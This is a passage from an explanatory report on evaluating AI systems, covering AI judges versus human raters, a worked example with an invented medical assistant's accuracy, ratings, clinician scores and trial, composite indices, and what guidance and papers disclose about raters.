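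Lin's results were similar. Using questionnaires from 40 people to reset each rater's threshold raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and cut the share of people on whom raters disagreed from 40% to 20%. Much of the remaining disagreement arose because raters ranked people differently. Even when every rater had to select the same number of people, two raters with good accuracy disagreed on 18% of people. Lin compares this to two scales that rank people's weights differently, which resetting the zero can't fix.

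AI judges also make mistakes on different cases than people do. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models rate 1,600 summaries of news articles that people had already rated. They used the Rasch model to estimate each summary's quality, then identified the ratings that were still far from its predictions. The larger language models' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.69 with those of human experts, but the two groups' agreement about which cases were hard to rate was only 0.09. The language models had more trouble judging whether a summary matched its article, while people had more trouble with whether it was coherent. An evaluator who checks only the cases that people find difficult will therefore miss many of the AI judge's mistakes.

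A further problem with judging helpfulness is that the ratings used to correct the judge are usually opinions too. Tan and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators and concluded that their method was "a sufficient proxy for human judgement". A judge that passes this test may save a lot of money, but it can't show that the annotators were wrong.

*Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 50 tasks in which social scientists used a language model to measure something, such as whether a post was offensive. The social scientists compared the results with human labels or another method for most tasks, but reported no check for eight. For 29 tasks, they never defined what they were measuring beyond a word or short phrase, which left terms like "offensive" open to the model's interpretation.

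An AI judge's ratings could be more like measurements if evaluators tested the judge against something other than opinions. Suppose a judge reads instructions for fixing printers and predicts with 85% accuracy whether the instructions will work, while users who read them are right 60% of the time. An evaluator would then have good reason to trust the judge over the users' ratings. But if a message consoles a grieving reader and the judge gives it a low rating, the judge has failed to predict her response.

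## How to design and report evaluations of each kind

Whether an answer key, a panel of users or an AI judge is the right scorer depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Suppose a health service is considering an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. Its managers would like to claim that:

- the assistant answers medical questions correctly
- patients find it helpful
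- clinicians approve of its advice
- patients who use it make better decisions about their care

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to decide why they are testing a model before they choose a benchmark. They should then define what they want to measure and what they are leaving out. It also helps to ask whose judgement could show each claim to be false.

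Medical evidence can overturn the claim about correct answers, but nobody's opinion can. Patients can overturn the claim that they find the assistant helpful, even if every doctor thinks they should find it helpful. Clinicians can likewise overturn the claim that they approve of the advice, but they can't settle whether it is safe, because evidence of harm could show that they were wrong. The claim about decisions depends on what patients decide, regardless of what anyone thinks of the advice.

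The health service therefore needs different evidence for each claim. Its results below are invented but realistic.

### Accuracy: record the conditions, then change them

The service has 2,000 medical questions with an answer key. The International Network warns against adjusting the prompt on the questions used for the final score, and suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the reported result. The evaluator tries prompts on 1,600 questions, then tests the assistant on the other 400, of which it gets 352 right, or 88%, with a 95% interval of 85% to 91%.

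To make this result repeatable, the evaluator records the exact version of the model, the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools, the marking program and the date, and keeps all the replies. She also records which company ran the model, because some companies run a compressed version or limit how much text it can read. She reports any replies containing a remark that this seems to be a test.

Some researchers who test health chatbots already record much of this under a reporting guideline called CHART. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* compares five chatbots' answers to questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. The researchers asked the questions through the chatbots' public websites and reported when and from where they did so. They compared the finished products rather than the underlying models, and the health service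 should do the same.

The evaluator then changes the conditions. The assistant scores 86% with a reworded prompt, 84% inside the finished app, and 79% on 200 questions that doctors wrote last month. The drop from 88% to 79% is too large to be chance, but the new questions may be harder. To check, she gives both sets to an older model whose training ended before either set was written. If the older model scores about 70% on both, the new questions are probably no harder, and the assistant probably saw some of the older questions in training. In that case, the service should report the 79%.

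An evaluator comparing several models should always score them the same way, but may prompt them differently. The International Network points out that testing a model with a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what it can do. If patients will use a product unmodified, the evaluator should test it with its built-in prompt.

### Ratings: name the raters and what they knew

The service writes to 1,500 randomly chosen adult patients and offers £10 to anyone who asks the assistant a health question of their own and rates its helpfulness from 1 to 5. Of these, 300 take part. They know that an AI model is replying, as patients will after release, but they don't know which company made it. The mean rating is 4.3.

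All of these details belong in the report, including the 1,200 people who didn't reply, since people who like new technology may be more willing to volunteer. For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues also reported that they paid participants £9 an hour, hid the models' names, and removed people who got three warnings for low effort, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample.

What raters hear beforehand also affects their ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. If the service's letter had described the assistant as "award-winning", the 4.3 might have been a 4.6, so the evaluator should publish the letter.

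*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two Namibian languages, includes other useful precautions. Raters will see the translations in random order and won't know which system produced each one. Each session will include 5 to 10 translations already known to be good or bad, so that the organisers can exclude raters whose scores for these are far off. The plan also acknowledges that most of the volunteers will be supporters of the project.

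Known-bad items need more care when an evaluation measures how helpful patients find a reply. If the evaluator drops patients for disliking a reply she considers good, her own opinion shapes the result. She can safely include a reply that no attentive reader would accept, such as advice about a sprained ankle for someone who asked about a rash.

Because each of the 300 patients rated only her own conversation, the service also asks another 60 patients to read and rate the same 20 conversations. These ratings of other people's conversations shouldn't replace the 4.3, but they show how much patients differ in rating the same conversation.

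The report should also give the spread of ratings. Of the 300 patients, 60% gave a 5, 22% a 4, 8% a 3, 6% a 2 and 4% a 1. The 240 who usually read in English gave an average rating of 4.5, while the 60 who usually read in another language gave 3.4. The service can act on that gap, for example by offering the assistant in more languages.

### Clinicians' verdicts and patients' decisions

Six clinicians score 150 of the assistant's replies against a rubric. Three of them score each reply separately before they discuss it, so that the evaluator can report how often they disagreed. On average, the replies earn 72% of the available points. At least two clinicians judge the advice dangerous in 6 replies, or 4% (95% interval about 2% to 8%). The evaluator should report this share separately from the average score, because good replies can't make up for dangerous ones.

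An AI judge could apply the rubric to thousands more replies. RAND found that AI grading with a single rubric sometimes matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost, and that splitting the rubric into separate criteria made the grading less accurate. Clinicians are experts, though, so the evaluator should first compare the judge's scores with theirs on the 150 replies they have scored.

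If she is comparing assistants from different companies, she should check the judge separately for each. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* did this with three human raters. The gap between the AI judge's average and theirs was 0.33 points for work done with GPT models and 0.15 for work done with Claude models, but the difference between those gaps could be due to chance.

None of this shows whether the assistant helps anyone. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* scored chatbots' replies for safety, accuracy and empathy without involving patients, and it warns readers not to treat the scores as evidence of patient outcomes. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis health advice* gives a similar warning. It tested five chatbots on 61 questions and found unsafe or potentially misleading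 content from all five, but it couldn't determine whether users would have understood the advice.

The health service therefore runs a trial. It gives 1,000 adults a description of symptoms and randomly assigns half to use the assistant and half to use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Each person chooses between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. A panel of doctors has agreed on the right choice in advance. Of the people with the assistant, 58% choose correctly, compared with 55% of those without it. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3 to +9.

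The trial was too small to detect such a modest benefit. A power analysis, which calculates how large a study must be to detect an effect of a given size, would have shown this beforehand. For an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 55% to 65%, the service needs about 370 people in each group, and for a rise from 55% to 58%, it needs about 4,300.

### Four results and the decisions they support

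| Evidence | Result | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% on 400 older questions, 79% on 200 new ones | Whether the assistant is worth testing further |
| Patients' ratings | 4.3 out of 5 (4.5 for usual readers of English, 3.4 for others) | Whether patients like these would welcome it, and who needs a better version |
| Clinicians' rubric | 72% of points, dangerous advice in 6 of 150 replies | Which faults to fix before release |
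| Effect on decisions | +3 points (−3 to +9) | Whether to claim that it improves patients' decisions |

On these results, the service should not release the assistant yet, because about one reply in 25 could put a patient in danger. It also can't claim that the assistant improves decisions. It could truthfully advertise that patients liked the assistant, but many readers would take that to mean the advice was good.

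The developer can also use the table to find the problem. Accuracy on new questions is fairly high, but patients' decisions hardly improve, so patients may be misunderstanding correct advice or leaving out symptoms. Reading the trial conversations would be a better next step than training the model on more medical facts.

### When one index is defensible

A manager may prefer a single number, so the evaluator could put every result on a scale from 0 to 100 and average them. Accuracy on the older questions is 88, the rating becomes 82 if 1 counts as 0 and 5 as 100, the rubric score is 72, and the share of correct decisions is 58. The average is 75.

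Suppose the developer then makes the assistant more reassuring. Accuracy stays at 88 and patients' ratings rise to 94, but the rubric score falls to 62 and correct decisions fall to 56. The average is still 75, even though the assistant now serves patients worse.

The index also depends on everything its parts depend on. If half the patients in the sample had usually read in another language, the mean rating would have been about 3.95 and the index 73, even though the assistant was the same. Someone who saw only the index fall from 75 to 73 couldn't tell whether the assistant, the questions or the patients had changed.

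Combining scores makes more sense when they all measure the same thing. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately, but note that combining several measures of one concept can help if no single measure is good enough. For example, the average score on three sets of medical questions would be a reasonable index of medical knowledge.

An index that combines scores for different properties can still help with a particular decision, such as which of five assistants to buy. The buyer should choose the weights before seeing the results, set a minimum score for any property where strengths elsewhere can't make up for a low score, and publish the component scores. The weights then reflect the buyer's priorities, and another buyer can change them.

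*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes "measurement trees", which show the separate scores behind a combined one. Each summary score appears above the scores it combines, along with the rule for combining them. One tree ranks above another of the same design only if it does at least as well on every score. By that standard, neither version of the health assistant ranks above the other, which seems right because one does better on ratings and the other on the rubric and decisions. The researchers caution that, without better ways to show uncertainty, the trees are more suitable for describing models than for comparing them.

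NIST (2025), the US standards agency, used such trees in a pilot called ARIA. Risk scores ran up to 10, with higher scores for greater risk. In realistic use of a meal-planning application, trained annotators' labels gave a score of 3.56 and users' own answers gave 2.03, for an average of 2.80. For an application that discussed television series without giving away the plot, annotators' labels gave 3.58 and users' answers gave 5.00. Reporting only the averages would have hidden that the two groups disagreed, and that the group giving the higher score changed between applications.

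The rule for combining scores also affected the overall score. The meal planner scored 6.30 on scripted prompts, 3.39 when testers tried to make it fail, and 2.80 in realistic use. Its overall score was the worst of the three, 6.30, whereas the mean would have been 4.16. Using the worst score suits a safety decision because good behaviour in one setting doesn't cancel a danger in another.

### What guidance covers and what researchers disclose

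Official guidance is most detailed for evaluations without human raters. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 of voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks, and mentioned plans for guidelines on other types of evaluation. The International Network's guide, from July, also covers only automated evaluations. It excludes the interpretation of results and trials of whether AI helps people do a task. It tells evaluators to check AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample, but not how to choose or describe the people who make them.

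NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, is a closer match for the claim about patients' decisions. It gives a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals and the real-world effects of its AI system. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (results hold in real use) and reproducibility.

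Researchers often leave out what readers need to know about raters. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers. The papers gave some information about recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks, but mentioned raters' training for only 18.7% and their language proficiency for 24.0%. Researchers released the instructions for 34.1%. They disclosed less when they used people to evaluate models than when they used people to build datasets.

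In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers on longer AI-written texts for 20 details about human evaluation. They counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it, yet the median paper reported only 7. The typical study had three raters, and none of the 284 used a power analysis to choose its sample size. About 65% gave no information about the platform used to recruit raters. This is consistent with the 90.4% above, because a paper can describe its raters as "experts" or "crowdworkers" without saying where they came from.

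Checklists may not be enough to fix this. Leading language-technology conferences introduced one in 2022, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial jump in reporting afterwards. Reporting had already been improving, and the improvement then slowed.

NIST's pilot shows that fuller disclosure is possible, because NIST published the instructions for testers, the complete questionnaires and the number of annotators. Readers can see that seven people labelled 508 conversations and that the part of the score for how useful the replies were depends on the judgments of only two of them.

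### Cost, privacy and flattering panels

Describing raters takes very little space, as Mei and colleagues showed by fitting the essentials of their own study into one paragraph. Even a short description needs checking, because they report 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions in that paragraph but 81% in their methods section.

Collecting the judgements is more expensive, but evaluators can reserve experts for checking cheaper methods. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimated that human annotation of 41 papers cost €6,300, or about €150 each. They tested language models against those annotations, then paid €8,300 to process more than 1,600 papers with the best one, or about €5 each. Correcting for judges' biases can also save money. In simulations by Katoch and colleagues, it usually produced reliable rankings from fewer comparisons, at almost no extra cost.

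A claim that an assistant improves decisions requires a trial with patients, and cheaper grading can't replace that trial. A developer who can't afford a trial can drop the claim and still report an accuracy score.

Privacy is a more serious objection, especially when few people can do the rating. If a report lists each rater's dialect, region, age and profession, neighbours may recognise the only nurse in her sixties from a particular district. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* plans to publish such details only as totals for the whole group. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against reporting standards that push researchers to collect sensitive data they don't need. The health service could ask only about characteristics likely to affect the ratings, and merge any group of fewer than ten people with another. The report would lose some detail, but it would still show that people who usually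 read English rated the assistant higher.

Developers might also choose a population that likes their product. The health assistant's developer could recruit only people who usually read in English and truthfully report a 4.5. Naming the raters doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers notice. If the report says "adults who usually read in English", a clinic with many other patients knows that the score may not apply to those patients.

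A developer might test six rater populations and publish only the best result. Preregistration, which means fixing the research plan before collecting data, makes this harder. The plan should name the rater population, which should match the people who will use the product. The developer should also report the results for every population it tests. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer ran other tests in private, so for important claims an independent evaluator should recruit the raters.
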